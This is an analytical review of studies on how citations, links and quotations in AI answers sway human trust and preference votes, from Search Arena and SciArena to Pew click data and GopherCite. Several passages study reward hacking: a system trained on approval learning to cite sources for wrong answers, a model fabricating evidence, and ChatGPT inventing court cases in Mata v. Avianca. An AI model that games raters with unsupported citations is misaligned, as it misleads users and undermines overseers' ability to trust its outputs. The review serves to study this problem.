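In 2014, Tal and Wansink reported that a trivial bar chart made people more likely to believe in a new drug. Participants read that the drug cut the share of people who caught a cold from 87% to 47%, and some also saw a chart of the same two numbers. About 68% of those who saw only the text said the drug reduced illness, compared with 97% of those who also saw the chart. Tal and Wansink attributed the difference to charts looking scientific.

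Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts*, suspected that the chart might have persuaded people simply by helping them understand the numbers. They ran four replications with 623 people and couldn't reproduce the original effect. In the first, 90% believed the drug worked without the chart and 87% with it. In the fourth, which used American participants like the original, the chart made people less convinced. Across all four, the chart probably helped understanding slightly and very likely reduced persuasion.

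The original experiments had only about 60 participants each, so the replications should count for more. They also show a problem for research on citations, because an addition that repeats the text can still make it clearer, and a citation can give information even to someone who doesn't open it. If a link shows that a claim comes from a national health agency, it may be sensible to trust the claim more. Experiments with irrelevant or broken links help separate the effect of this information from the effect of merely showing a citation.

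### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Five citations instead of one | Expertise in the subject | Finding a bad source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue for people not thinking hard | More approval | Weaker effect, if experts read more closely | Less approval of that answer |
| Being able to check | Little change | Weaker effect, if experts can judge the claim themselves | Less approval, and more checking later |
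| Endorsement by others | More approval, if the sources seem independent | Weaker effect, if experts need others' opinions less | One endorsement lost |
| Sign of work | More approval, if each citation seems to mean more work | Little change, unless experts know how cheap citations are | Less approval of later answers too |

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, which fits the idea that being able to check is enough to reassure them. But 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations checked at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. If the option to check mainly reassured people, the extra citations shouldn't have made them check more. Some of those checks may have been accidental, though, because a mouse is more likely to pass over five citation numbers than one.

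Voters in *Search Arena* favoured answers with more citations. This preference fits the cue, endorsement and work explanations equally well, so the votes can't show which one is right.

Expertise does weaken the effect of irrelevant neuroscience, and probably of meaningless equations. What seems to protect people is being able to judge the addition itself, rather than being used to the kind of text it appears in. A cardiologist might recognise from its title that a cited paper can't support a claim about heart drugs, but would have no such advantage with a row of bare numbers. (Expert raters' votes on cited answers are a more direct test.)

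The effect of checking sources is harder to interpret, because all four explanations imply that a reader who finds a bad source should think less of the answer. They differ more on whether the reader should also trust later answers less. Ding and colleagues found no significant drop in trust in later answers after people had discovered a random link. This is weak evidence that people respond to citations as a fresh cue in each answer, since people who treated them as a sign of work should have learned to discount them. People may well learn over a longer period, as the users interviewed in 2026 seem to have done after following links to fake websites.

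### Why a reasonable rule can be exploited

A rater who prefers answers with citations isn't necessarily being careless. Suppose a system writes 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right and 400 are wrong. It gives citations with 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, because right answers are easier to find sources for. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a cited answer is right are

$$\frac{600}{400} \times \frac{0.80}{0.20} = 6$$

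So 86% of cited answers are right, compared with 60% of all answers. A rater who can't judge the content has good reason to prefer the cited answer, and may reasonably decide that opening every source isn't worth the time.

Now suppose that developers train the system on these ratings. Citations earn approval whether or not the answer is right, so the system learns to attach them to everything. It adds citations to 440 answers that had none, and 320 of those are wrong. The odds that a cited answer is right become

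$$\frac{600}{400} \times \frac{1.00}{1.00} = 1.5$$

Cited answers are now right 60% of the time, no more often than answers in general. Approval has risen although no answer has improved. A rater who assumes cited answers are as accurate as they used to be overestimates their accuracy by 26 percentage points. The rater would have to check many answers to discover the change, and most of the benefit would go to other people.

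Occasional checks could prevent this if raters punished bad citations hard enough. Let $q$ be the chance that a rater checks, $g$ the approval a bad citation gains when nobody checks, and $L$ the approval it loses, relative to having no citation, when somebody does. Bad citations stop paying when

$$qL > (1 - q)g$$

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked about a tenth of the answers with citations, and citations raised trust by about 0.4 points. For checking to cancel that gain on average, discovering a bad citation would have to push the rating at least 3.6 points below that of an answer with no citations. Answers whose random citations people had checked averaged only 0.18 points below answers with no citations. That estimate is uncertain, but it is far short of 3.6.

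A preference vote can penalize bad citations more severely, because a rater who finds one can choose the other answer. If unchecked citations raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, roughly the size of the effect in *Search Arena*, bad citations stop helping once raters check about one answer in eleven. This assumes that every check finds the bad citation and that every rater who finds one votes against the answer, even when it is better written or more pleasant to read than the alternative.

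## What preference votes reveal about cited answers

Votes on a public website suggest that people reward irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones, but votes by researchers suggest that irrelevant citations lower approval. Both groups voted on answers to questions that people chose to ask, whereas most of the experiments above used prepared answers. However, nobody randomised the citations in either set of votes.

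### Votes from the public

Search Arena opened on 18 March 2025 as a tab on the Chatbot Arena website. Two anonymous models search the web and put clickable citations in their answers. The visitor can then pick a winner, call a tie or call both answers bad, without having to open a link. In seven weeks, Miroyan and colleagues collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, from users in 136 countries.

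Users asked for a simple fact in only about a fifth of their questions. In most of the others they wanted something like a recommendation, an analysis or instructions, so many votes can't be marked right or wrong. As a check, three experts judged 100 of the pairs. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The votes therefore reflect some differences in quality, along with a lot of personal taste.

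Users favoured longer answers (a coefficient of 0.334) as well as answers with more citations (0.209, as given earlier). Longer answers usually have more citations, but length alone probably doesn't explain the preference for citations. In an early release of about 7,000 votes, Miroyan and colleagues put length, number of citations and type of source into the same model, and both length and number of citations remained significant.

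The preference for citations also depended on the type of question. It was strongest for analysis, such as weighing the pros and cons of nuclear energy, and not significant for practical guidance, such as how to install a program. People can often test instructions by following them, so they may rely less on citations.

With the number of citations held constant, users slightly favoured answers that cited technical sites, blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured answers that cited Wikipedia (−0.071, or about 48% of otherwise even votes). After looking at some of the losing answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date for questions about current events.

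### Sorting citations by support

To find out whether users preferred citations that supported the answer, Miroyan and colleagues had to compare the claims with the cited pages. They did this for a sample:

1. They took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of question, 780 in all.
2. They downloaded more than 20,000 cited pages and left out samples with pages they couldn't retrieve.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, split each answer into claims and paired each claim with the web address cited for it.
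4. The same model read each claim alongside the page and labelled the pair as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. In the telescope answer described earlier, the claim about the first image of a planet and the page about the Pillars of Creation would probably count as an irrelevant pair.
5. The researchers counted the pairs of each kind in every answer and added the three counts to the Bradley-Terry model.

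Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. For an answer one standardised unit ahead in an otherwise even contest, these translate into chances of winning of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.285}} \approx 57.1\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.273}} \approx 56.8\%$$

Citations that contradicted the answer had no significant effect on users' votes. Such citations are probably rare, which would make the estimate imprecise, so this result doesn't show that users ignored contradictions.

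In a conference poster, Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users "are not sensitive to relevance and quality of the cited sources". That goes further than the data allow, partly because the sample was small. For evenly matched votes, the standard error of a standardised coefficient is about $2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of votes. If all 780 conversations had a vote, and the two counts were unrelated, a rough 95% interval for the gap between the coefficients is

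$$(0.285 - 0.273) \pm 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{780}} \approx 0.01 \pm 0.20$$

At the upper end, a unit of supporting citations would be worth about 5 percentage points more than a unit of irrelevant ones, a difference the study could easily have missed.

The researchers found that the "irrelevant" label also covered tangentially related pages and claims that went subtly beyond their source. The labelling model had no option for partial support. A user who opened such a page and gave the answer some credit for it wouldn't be making much of a mistake.

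Answer length could also explain this result. The researchers describe adding only the three citation counts to this model, and longer answers tend to contain more claims of every kind. Users who liked long answers and ignored citations could therefore produce two similar positive coefficients. The check that separated length from the total number of citations doesn't rule this out, because it didn't sort the citations by support.

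The votes show fairly clearly that answers with more irrelevant citations didn't lose votes because of them. The coefficient of 0.273 is well above zero, even with a generous allowance for error. The result doesn't extend to fabricated or broken references, because the researchers excluded pages they couldn't retrieve.

### Votes from researchers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to questions about scientific literature, such as how DNA methylation regulates gene expression during fruit ripening. The initial raters were 102 researchers, mostly PhD and other graduate students, who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers. Each had an hour of training. The platform has since opened to other users, and by January 2026 it had collected more than 20,000 votes on 47 models.

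SciArena controls the answers more tightly than Search Arena does. For each question, the platform searches a database of papers, selects 30 excerpts or abstracts and gives the same 30 to both models. It asks the models for plain text, and another model then removes any remaining differences in formatting. The answers therefore differ in how they use the papers but not in which papers the search found.

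Zhao and colleagues sampled 3,000 votes and had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, sort the citations by comparing each cited excerpt with what the answer said about it. They combined irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category.

| Feature | Search Arena coefficient | Chance of winning | SciArena coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% | 0.039 | 51% |
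| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 57% | 0.155 | 54% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 57% | −0.154 (including contradicting) | 46% |
| Length | 0.334 | 58% | 0.141 | 54% |

(The chances are for an answer one standardised unit ahead on that feature in an otherwise even contest.)

Researchers rewarded citations that supported the answer and penalised those that didn't by almost the same amount. That would explain why the total number of citations hardly mattered, since the total combines these opposite effects.

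The gap between supporting and unsupporting citations in SciArena is 0.31, with a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.41 by the same rough calculation as before. The interval for Search Arena was about −0.19 to 0.21. So the two platforms probably differ, although sampling error could account for part of the difference.

The votes don't show that researchers checked the citations. An answer that misreports its sources may also be vague or wrong in ways that a specialist notices without opening the cited papers. Zhao and colleagues examined 100 cases in which users disliked both answers or voted against one of the top three models. The five most common faults were conflict with the cited papers, evasive answers, missing detail, misused terminology and poor structure. If these faults tend to occur together, answers with bad citations lose votes partly because of their other faults.

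### More sources, fewer repeats

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, keeping those with a clear winner and at least one citation in each answer. The researchers added 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another collection of scientific questions, in which 31 PhD-level annotators rated the answers. Raters in both collections could consult the cited sources. After a wide search, the researchers found no other collection that met their requirements.

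They separated the number of citations from the diversity of the sources. Diversity is measured by entropy:

$$D = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. An answer that cites one paper five times and three others once each has twice as many citations but a diversity of 1.55.

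Hou and colleagues then fitted a mixed-effects regression, which resembles the Bradley-Terry model but lets effects vary between groups of votes. In the SciArena data, the groups included the models that wrote the answers, the subject and the type of question. The regression also controlled for the length of the answers and for how much each one contained that the other didn't. The results are changes in the chance of winning, in percentage points, for a difference one standard deviation larger:

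| Feature | SciArena | 95% interval | ResearchQA | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of sources | +1.8 | 0.1 to 3.5 | +11.7 | 5.3 to 18.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −5.3 to −1.8 | −6.5 | −12.9 to −0.1 |
| Mismatched citations | not measured | | −10.1 | −17.0 to −3.2 |
| Length | −1.2 | −3.4 to 1.0 | +21.4 | 13.9 to 29.0 |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 | 1.0 to 7.4 | −0.2 | −8.7 to 8.2 |

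The negative effect of citation count is the effect of adding citations while diversity stays the same. If an answer cites each of its four papers twice instead of once, its number of citations doubles but its diversity stays at 2. Raters seem to have disliked this kind of repetition. Citing a fifth paper raises both measures, which have opposite effects on raters' preferences.

This makes the conflict with Search Arena smaller than it looks. Miroyan and colleagues describe their measure as the number of cited *sources*, which is closer to diversity than to a citation count that includes repeats. People could like seeing many sources and still dislike seeing the same one cited in every sentence.

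A mismatched citation is a number in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites. Raters penalised these heavily. Hou and colleagues call this a sensible reaction, since a mismatch can be a sign of an invented citation. It is also a fault that a rater can find without opening a source. (The four model judges in the study, which saw the same answers, showed no significant penalty.)

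The diversity effect in SciArena and the citation-count effect in ResearchQA are only just significant (p = 0.043 and p = 0.048). The ResearchQA estimates could also reflect differences between models, because every comparison was between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression doesn't control for which one wrote each answer. If raters prefer one model because it reasons better, and that model also tends to write longer answers with more varied sources, the estimated effects of length and diversity would include the effect of better reasoning. This may partly explain why the ResearchQA effects are so much larger.

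### Why the results differ

The choice of controls clearly affects the estimates. For votes from the same platform, Zhao and colleagues report a small positive effect of citation count, while Hou and colleagues report a negative one. The effect of length also changes from clearly positive to slightly negative and not significant. The two analyses use somewhat different sets of votes, but a change in raters is unlikely to explain these differences. The later study compares answers of similar diversity and content, so its coefficients measure a different effect.

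Shared documents probably matter as well. In Search Arena, each system ran its own search, so a long list of sources could reflect better research. One of Perplexity's models won 63.9% of its contests when set to retrieve a large amount of web content and 57.6% on the medium setting. The version that retrieved more also cited more. The Bradley-Terry model adjusts for each version's average strength, but not for differences in how much the same system finds from one question to the next. When it finds more, its answers may be both better and more heavily cited. In SciArena, extra citations can't reflect a better search, because both models start from the same 30 texts.

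Expertise could explain why researchers penalised bad citations when the public didn't. Specialists can compare a claim with what they already know, and sometimes with what they remember of the cited paper. SciArena makes this easier by giving the authors and year in the text, as in "Li et al. 2025a", whereas many systems show only a number. An effect of expertise would also fit the earlier finding that people resist irrelevant neuroscience when they can judge the neuroscience itself. But SciArena's first raters were also trained and told to evaluate answers as a task, which may have made them more careful than visitors who wanted an answer for themselves.

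Question type seems a less likely reason for the weak effect of citation count in SciArena. Most questions there ask for an explanation of a concept, the state of a field or its open problems. These are fairly close to analysis questions, for which the effect was strongest in Search Arena. If question type were the main influence, SciArena should show a stronger effect than average.

The coefficients also use different scales. One standardised unit is based on the spread of citation counts within each platform, so it can represent many citations on one platform and few on the other. A coefficient of 0.209 against 0.039 therefore doesn't mean that each citation was worth five times as much to the public.

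SciArena differs from Search Arena in its raters, search method, citation format and subject matter, so we can't tell from the existing votes how much each contributes. I wouldn't credit expertise alone, because shared documents and controls could account for much of the difference in citation count. Expertise is the more natural explanation for the penalty on bad citations.

### What the votes can't show

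In *Search Arena & What We're Learning About Human Preference*, a post on the platform's website, King, Miroyan and Wu write that "simply having more citations makes a model more likely to win a vote". The paper behind the post is more cautious and describes its analysis as purely correlational. It notes that accuracy and coverage may be related to the number of citations, and leaves that question to later work.

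One comparison in the paper comes close to testing whether visible citations win votes. Miroyan and colleagues ran the same Gemini model with and without web search. On the general chat part of the site, where they hid the citations, the version with search won 143 votes and the version without it won 156, with 245 ties. In Search Arena, where citations were visible, the version without search won 90 votes against models with search and lost 126. The visible citations may explain the difference, but the comparison can't isolate their effect because Search Arena users ask more questions that need a search, and the version without search faced different models there.

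Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked people which of two sentences should carry a citation, and built a collection of 6,000 labelled sentences in eight categories. This shows where people want citations, but not whether the citations they get make them approve of an unsupported answer.

Search Arena randomised the format of citations, showing some answers in the provider's own style and others in a standard one. In the early release, Miroyan and colleagues found a small advantage for the standard style (0.044, or about 51% of otherwise even votes), but they found no significant effect in the full data. The platform could also randomise the links in the same way.

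A decisive experiment would keep the text of both answers fixed and vary the citations on one of them, chosen at random. Voters would see that answer with its original citations, no citations, or the same number of links to irrelevant pages. If the answer won as many votes with irrelevant links as with its original citations, and fewer with none, the presence of citations would be enough to raise approval. Including questions with known answers would show whether this also happens when the answer is wrong. Having researchers and members of the public vote on the same pairs would separate the effect of expertise from the effects of other differences between the platforms.

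Such an experiment would need many votes to detect small effects. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ in the share of votes won, each version needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{d^2} \approx \frac{3.9}{d^2}$$

Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would take about 1,600 votes per version. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 9,800, or around 29,000 for three versions, not counting ties. The platform that Miroyan and colleagues studied had collected 88,195 votes by 5 November 2025. Showing real users misleading links would raise an ethical problem, which the platform could reduce by asking for consent in advance and revealing the original sources after each vote.

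## How often people open the sources

How much a misleading link can gain depends on how often people look behind it. Published rates run from 1% to 42%, largely because the studies count different things. A reader who checks a citation properly goes through four steps:

1. noticing that the answer has a reference;
2. finding out where it leads, for example by hovering over the number with the mouse until the web address appears;
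3. opening the page;
4. comparing the page with the claim.

Readers can find different faults at each step. They can tell from the address alone that a link in an answer about the moon leads to a page about mortgages. They usually discover that a link is broken only when they try to open it. In the telescope answer described earlier, only a reader who reached the fourth step could have learned that neither page cited for the first image of a planet covered that image. None of the studies below observed the fourth step.

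### Hovering over a number

Ding and colleagues found that participants hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 (42%) hovered at least once, and those 83 did so in an average of 2.3 of their ten answers. These counts don't show whether anyone opened a cited page.

As noted earlier, some of these hovers may have been accidents. Among people who saw one citation per answer, 25% hovered at least once. If all of those hovers were accidental, and each of five citation numbers offered a separate chance of an accident, the share among people who saw five citations would be

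$$1 - (1 - 0.25)^5 \approx 76\%$$

The share was 58%. But the five numbers were next to each other in a short list, so they weren't really independent, and chance alone could produce a figure like 58%.

The supplement gives another clue. It reports a regression in which having citations added 0.423 checks per answer and having random ones subtracted 0.211. Since about 44% of the people with citations saw random ones, the average answer with citations received roughly

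$$0.423 - 0.44 \times 0.211 \approx 0.33 \text{ checks}$$

The paper describes this outcome as coded 0 or 1, but then the average should be close to 0.098, the share of answers that anyone checked. The figures make more sense if the outcome counts individual hovers, in which case a checked answer would have received about 3.4. Those hovers could come from a reader carefully going through a list of five links or from a mouse passing over the list.

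Participants hovered about as often at the end of the ten questions as at the beginning. The type of question made no significant difference either. Men, liberals and people living in cities hovered more than others, though Ding and colleagues are hesitant to conclude much from this because the sample was small.

### Does doubt come before or after the check?

People hovered more on answers they trusted less. Each extra point of trust on the 10-point scale was associated with 0.058 fewer hovers. Ding and colleagues take this as support for Baier's view of trust, since it suggests that people who already doubt an answer look at its sources.

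What participants saw when they hovered over the links may instead have lowered their trust, since they could hover before giving their rating. The regression offers some evidence against this, because hovering was still associated with lower trust after controlling for whether the links were random. If random links were the whole cause of the doubt, that control should have removed much of the association. It wouldn't remove doubt caused by a "valid" link to an unimpressive website.

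People hovered less over random citations than over valid ones, which is odd because they couldn't tell the two apart until they had hovered. The two groups may have differed by chance. Or people who found a mortgage page under the first number may have lost interest in the remaining links. That would mean they noticed the problem but didn't rate the system lower for it.

A better design would ask people to rate their trust in an answer before the links become active, and again after they have had a chance to use them. The first rating would show whether people who trust an answer less check more, and the change in ratings would show how checking affects trust.

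### Extra clicks and seconds

Li and Aral came closer to recording the third step, but they counted every click on a page, including clicks on its six rating questions. Participants who saw references made 0.33 more clicks per page and spent 5.9 seconds longer than those who saw the same AI answers without references.

People who saw reference links made about a third of a click more per page than the comparison group, which saw none, but this difference is a poor measure of how many links they opened. Four other groups also saw answers without reference links, and they differed from the comparison group by even more, making between 0.41 and 0.57 fewer clicks per page. Measured against those four groups, people with references made between 0.74 and 0.89 extra clicks per page.

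The extra time is also hard to interpret. Participants spent roughly 50 seconds on each page, including the six ratings, and references added about six seconds, or 12%. That average could mean that everyone glanced at the references for six seconds, or that one person in ten spent a minute reading a source.

Participants with references spent more time than the other groups on the first three pages, but then the difference shrank, as did the difference in clicks. Ding and colleagues saw no such decline, perhaps because their participants asked their own questions and because hovering over a citation takes less effort than opening a page.

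Li and Aral had broken or replaced some of the links, and they also looked for signs that participants noticed. An altered link changed the time spent on a page by 1.2 seconds and the number of clicks by 0.07, and neither change was significant. On the first page, where participants spent the most time, an altered link lowered trust in that answer by 0.028 points on the 7-point scale, with a standard error of 0.089. It lowered average trust across all nine answers by 0.024 points. Neither drop was significant.

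Li and Aral conclude that they found no evidence of participants noticing invalid references. That is accurate, but the test could easily have missed a small group who did. The 95% interval for the first answer is

$$-0.028 \pm 1.96 \times 0.089 \approx -0.20 \text{ to } +0.15$$

If one participant in ten opened the altered link and rated the answer 1.5 points lower because of it, average trust would fall by 0.15, well within the interval. The result is therefore consistent with nobody noticing the change, but also with a few people noticing and reacting strongly.

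Li and Aral also found that people who trusted AI answers more clicked slightly more, by about 0.11 clicks for each point of trust, and spent about a second less on the page. They suggest that trust may lead people to click with less critical evaluation. The finding seems to contradict Ding and colleagues, but it is weak evidence about who checks sources. The analysis pools everyone who saw AI answers, and about four fifths of them had no reference links, so most of the clicks must have been on the rating questions.

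### Clicks on Google's AI summaries

Both experiments paid people to rate answers. People searching for their own purposes seem to open cited sources much less often. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (July 2025) reported on the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary at the top of the results.

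On pages with a summary, people clicked on a source cited in it in 1% of visits, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They also ended their browsing session more often when there was a summary (26% against 16%).

Pew had to infer these clicks from the address each person visited next, which its software recorded. Pew repeated the searches in April to find out which links each page had offered. If the next address matched one of the first three sources in the summary, it counted as a click on a cited source. This method misses clicks on later sources, and some summaries may have changed between March and April. It can also overcount, because a link that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results counted towards the summary. On phones,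 Google sometimes hid the sources until the user tapped "Show more". These errors make the 1% approximate, but they would have to be very large to bring it close to the 10% of answers that people hovered over.

The team later checked whether different kinds of search could explain the lower number of clicks on ordinary results, in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). Their regression on the same data controlled for the wording of each search and how often each person generally clicks. The main coefficient for a summary was −0.68, so the odds of clicking on a result were about half as high when a summary was present ($e^{-0.68} \approx 0.51$).

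That figure applies to very short keyword searches. The model lets the gap vary with the wording, and it narrows for longer queries. For a ten-word question containing a noun and a verb, the coefficients add up to

$$-0.681 + 0.123 + 0.124 + 10 \times 0.019 \approx -0.24$$

The odds are then about 21% lower instead of 49%. This assumes that the model uses plain word counts. The term for questions is also not significant by itself. Long questions are the searches most likely to produce a summary, so the halving probably overstates the difference for many people who see one. Chapekis and colleagues add that observational data can't show whether the summaries caused people to click less.

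Google rejected the findings, calling the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative of its traffic, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. Google could settle the question with its own logs. Pew's panel was recruited by postal address to make it as representative as possible, although people who accept tracking software may differ from those who refuse.

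UCLA Anderson Review cites an analysis by SparkToro, a market research company, which found that up to 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a public website. That figure covers searches with and without AI summaries, and many of the people searching may have found what they needed on the results page. *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reports that brands cited in AI summaries appeared in search results more than twice as often as before but received about the same number of clicks, so clicks per appearance fell by more than half. The agency's data may not represent websites in general, and neither source reports how often people opened cited pages in 2026.

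| Study | What it recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations; 42% of people at least once |
| Li and Aral | All clicks and time on the page | 0.33 more clicks and 5.9 more seconds with references |
| Pew Research Center | Opening a cited page, inferred from the next address | 1% of visits to pages with a summary |

### Why the choice of step matters

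Under the assumptions used earlier for preference votes, bad citations stop gaining votes on balance once raters catch them in about one answer in eleven (9.1%). The hovering rate is just above this threshold, and the clicking rate is far below it. Ordinary behaviour might therefore be nearly enough to discourage bad citations if hovering exposed them, but it falls far short if raters have to open the page.

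Suppose voters caught bad citations only 1% of the time. An unchecked bad citation gains 5 percentage points in an otherwise even contest, and a caught one costs 50. The average gain would be

$$0.99 \times 5 - 0.01 \times 50 \approx 4.5 \text{ points}$$

So bad citations would keep about nine tenths of their advantage. They would keep even more if only 1% of voters open a source, and some of those who do will skim the page or misjudge whether it supports the claim.

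Voters may well open sources more often than searchers do, because a person choosing between two conflicting answers has more reason to check than a person looking up a shop's opening hours. To find out, a platform would have to record how often its voters open sources.

### What raters are asked to do

Raters for Rashkin et al. and Liu et al. had to read the sources to judge whether they supported the answers, but Search Arena users could vote for the answer they preferred without reading any sources.

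Zhao and colleagues let SciArena voters explain their choices in writing but didn't require it. Hou and colleagues report that evaluators had access to sources in SciArena and ResearchQA, but access doesn't show that anyone checked them. No one seems to have published how often paid preference raters open sources, although a website can easily record clicks on its links.

Reading every text supplied for a SciArena comparison could take about 45 minutes at an ordinary reading speed. SciArena gives both models the same 30 texts, and an excerpt can run to about 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), for a total of up to 14,400 tokens, or roughly 11,000 words. An answer may cite only some of those texts, so checking its citations would take less time. It would still take much longer than reading two answers and choosing one, so occasional spot checks seem more likely than complete ones.

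Flat payments also discourage checking. Li and Aral paid each participant $2.40, and the median participant finished in about 11 minutes. Spending an extra minute on the sources for each of the nine answers would have raised that to about 20 minutes for the same pay. Ding and colleagues paid $2 for a task that took a median of 17 minutes. Participants in both studies had a financial reason to accept what they saw, as does anyone paid per comparison.

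Agreement between raters doesn't show whether they checked the sources. Zhao and colleagues had a second expert judge 400 SciArena comparisons, and the two experts agreed 82% of the time. When raters rejudged their own comparisons at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time. These results show that the votes are stable, but raters who go by clear writing and plausible references will also agree with each other and with their own earlier votes.

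In another check, three of the paper's authors each reviewed 50 votes from the wider research community. Of the 150 votes, they judged 98 clearly reasonable, 23 defensible and 12 wrong. They didn't know the subject well enough to judge the other 17, and even experts have to read the source to judge a citation outside their field.

Recording which links voters opened would also help explain why SciArena's voters penalised unsupported citations. Checking would be the likely reason if the penalty appeared only when a voter had opened a source, but it couldn't be the reason if the penalty was just as large when nobody had opened one.

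Another approach is to remove the need to open the sources. OpenAI did this with WebGPT, an early web-searching system, by showing raters the passages the model had quoted.

### When checking is part of the job

People don't always check sources, even when their profession requires it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in federal court in New York, the claimant's lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find the cases. The judge ordered the claimant's lawyers to produce copies, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

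One of the lawyers tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, instead of looking for the decision in a legal database. ChatGPT said the case was real, but it had also produced the reference, so its answer was not independent evidence.

The other side discovered the invented cases because it knew where to look them up and had a strong reason to do so, since each side in a court case gains by finding faults in the other's brief. A rater who compares two chatbot answers usually gains nothing by finding a false reference, and there is no opposing side to check for one.

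## Quotations and excerpts offered for wrong answers

A quotation takes much less work to check than a link because the relevant words are already on the screen, and the rater only has to compare them with the answer. Software can also detect invented quotations by checking whether the words occur in the source. This matters because Wen and colleagues (2024) saw a model trained on human approval make up evidence for wrong answers. But a genuine quotation can also make a wrong answer look right.

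### What the software checks

The simplest check searches the source for the quoted words and rejects the quotation if it finds no match. In practice the check has to ignore trivial differences, so the fact-checking system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) first converts curly quotation marks and long dashes to plain ones and removes extra spaces. It then looks for one unbroken match of at least two words and eight characters, which prevents a single word such as "the" from counting as a verified quotation.

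Quotations with gaps are harder to handle. *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions about Canadian law, reports that its model often joined the opening of a legal provision to the subparagraph that applied and left out the text in between. Lawyers quote statutes this way too, so *GRACE* accepted a quotation if all its parts occurred in the act. But a gap can remove words that matter. Suppose a lease says "The tenant may not sublet the flat but may keep a cat without the landlord's consent." Someone could quote it as "The tenant may … sublet the flat … without the landlord's consent," which reverses the meaning even though every part is verbatim.

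A quotation can be accurate even if a check fails to match it to its source. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a check of 5.4 million quotations that a model offered as evidence about plants and animals. About 90% matched the records word for word. Some of the others came from parts of the records that the check didn't search. The researchers also warn that a match doesn't prove that the quotation supports the value recorded from it.

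### A genuine quotation for a false answer

Take this invented news report:

> Engineers inspected Harrow Bridge in May and reported that it was safe for lorries of up to 40 tonnes. In June, divers found that the river had washed away part of a pier. The council withdrew the engineers' report and closed the bridge to everything except bicycles.

In July, a driver asks whether a 30-tonne lorry can cross a bridge. The system answers "yes" and quotes the report: "the bridge was safe for lorries of up to 40 tonnes". The quotation matches the report word for word, so it passes the check. A rater who sees only the quotation would probably accept the answer.

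Under the test for support described earlier, the quotation alone supports the answer, but the whole report doesn't. Raters work faster when they see only an excerpt, but they then judge whether the excerpt supports the answer instead of whether the full source does.

Missing context is one of several faults that exact wording leaves open:

| Quotation offered for "yes" | Fault | What would reveal it |
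|---|---|---|
| "the bridge was safe for lorries of up to 40 tonnes" | Missing context | The next two sentences |
| "Harrow Bridge takes any lorry", from a haulage firm's advertisement | Unreliable source | Knowing who wrote it and why |
| "Lorries have used Harrow Road since 1931" | True, but about the road and not the bridge | Reading the quotation carefully |

Only the last of these faults is visible in the quotation itself.

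The more text a system can search, the easier it is to find a misleading excerpt. Suppose that one sentence in 200, read alone, seems to support a particular wrong answer. If sentences are independent, the chance that a 300-sentence document contains at least one of them is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{200}\right)^{300} \approx 78\%$$

With ten such documents, the chance is practically 100%. The rate of one in 200 is made up, but for any small rate, a convincing excerpt is weaker evidence when it was chosen as the best of thousands.

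### GopherCite

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, described GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backed each answer with one verbatim quotation. It worked as follows:

1. The system sent the question to Google Search and retrieved several pages.
2. A language model with 280 billion parameters read the pages and wrote an answer, the title of a page and a quotation from it.
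3. While the model wrote the quotation, software allowed only words that continued an exact match with the page. Without this constraint, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after its first stage of training.
4. The model produced up to 64 candidate answers, and a reward model chose the one with the highest score.

Human raters judged whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and "supported", meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Their instructions were to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. They also chose the better of two answers, and about 33,000 of these comparisons trained the reward model. The reward model was given the quotation but not the rest of the page, to match what users would see. It therefore could not penalise a quotation for what it left out.

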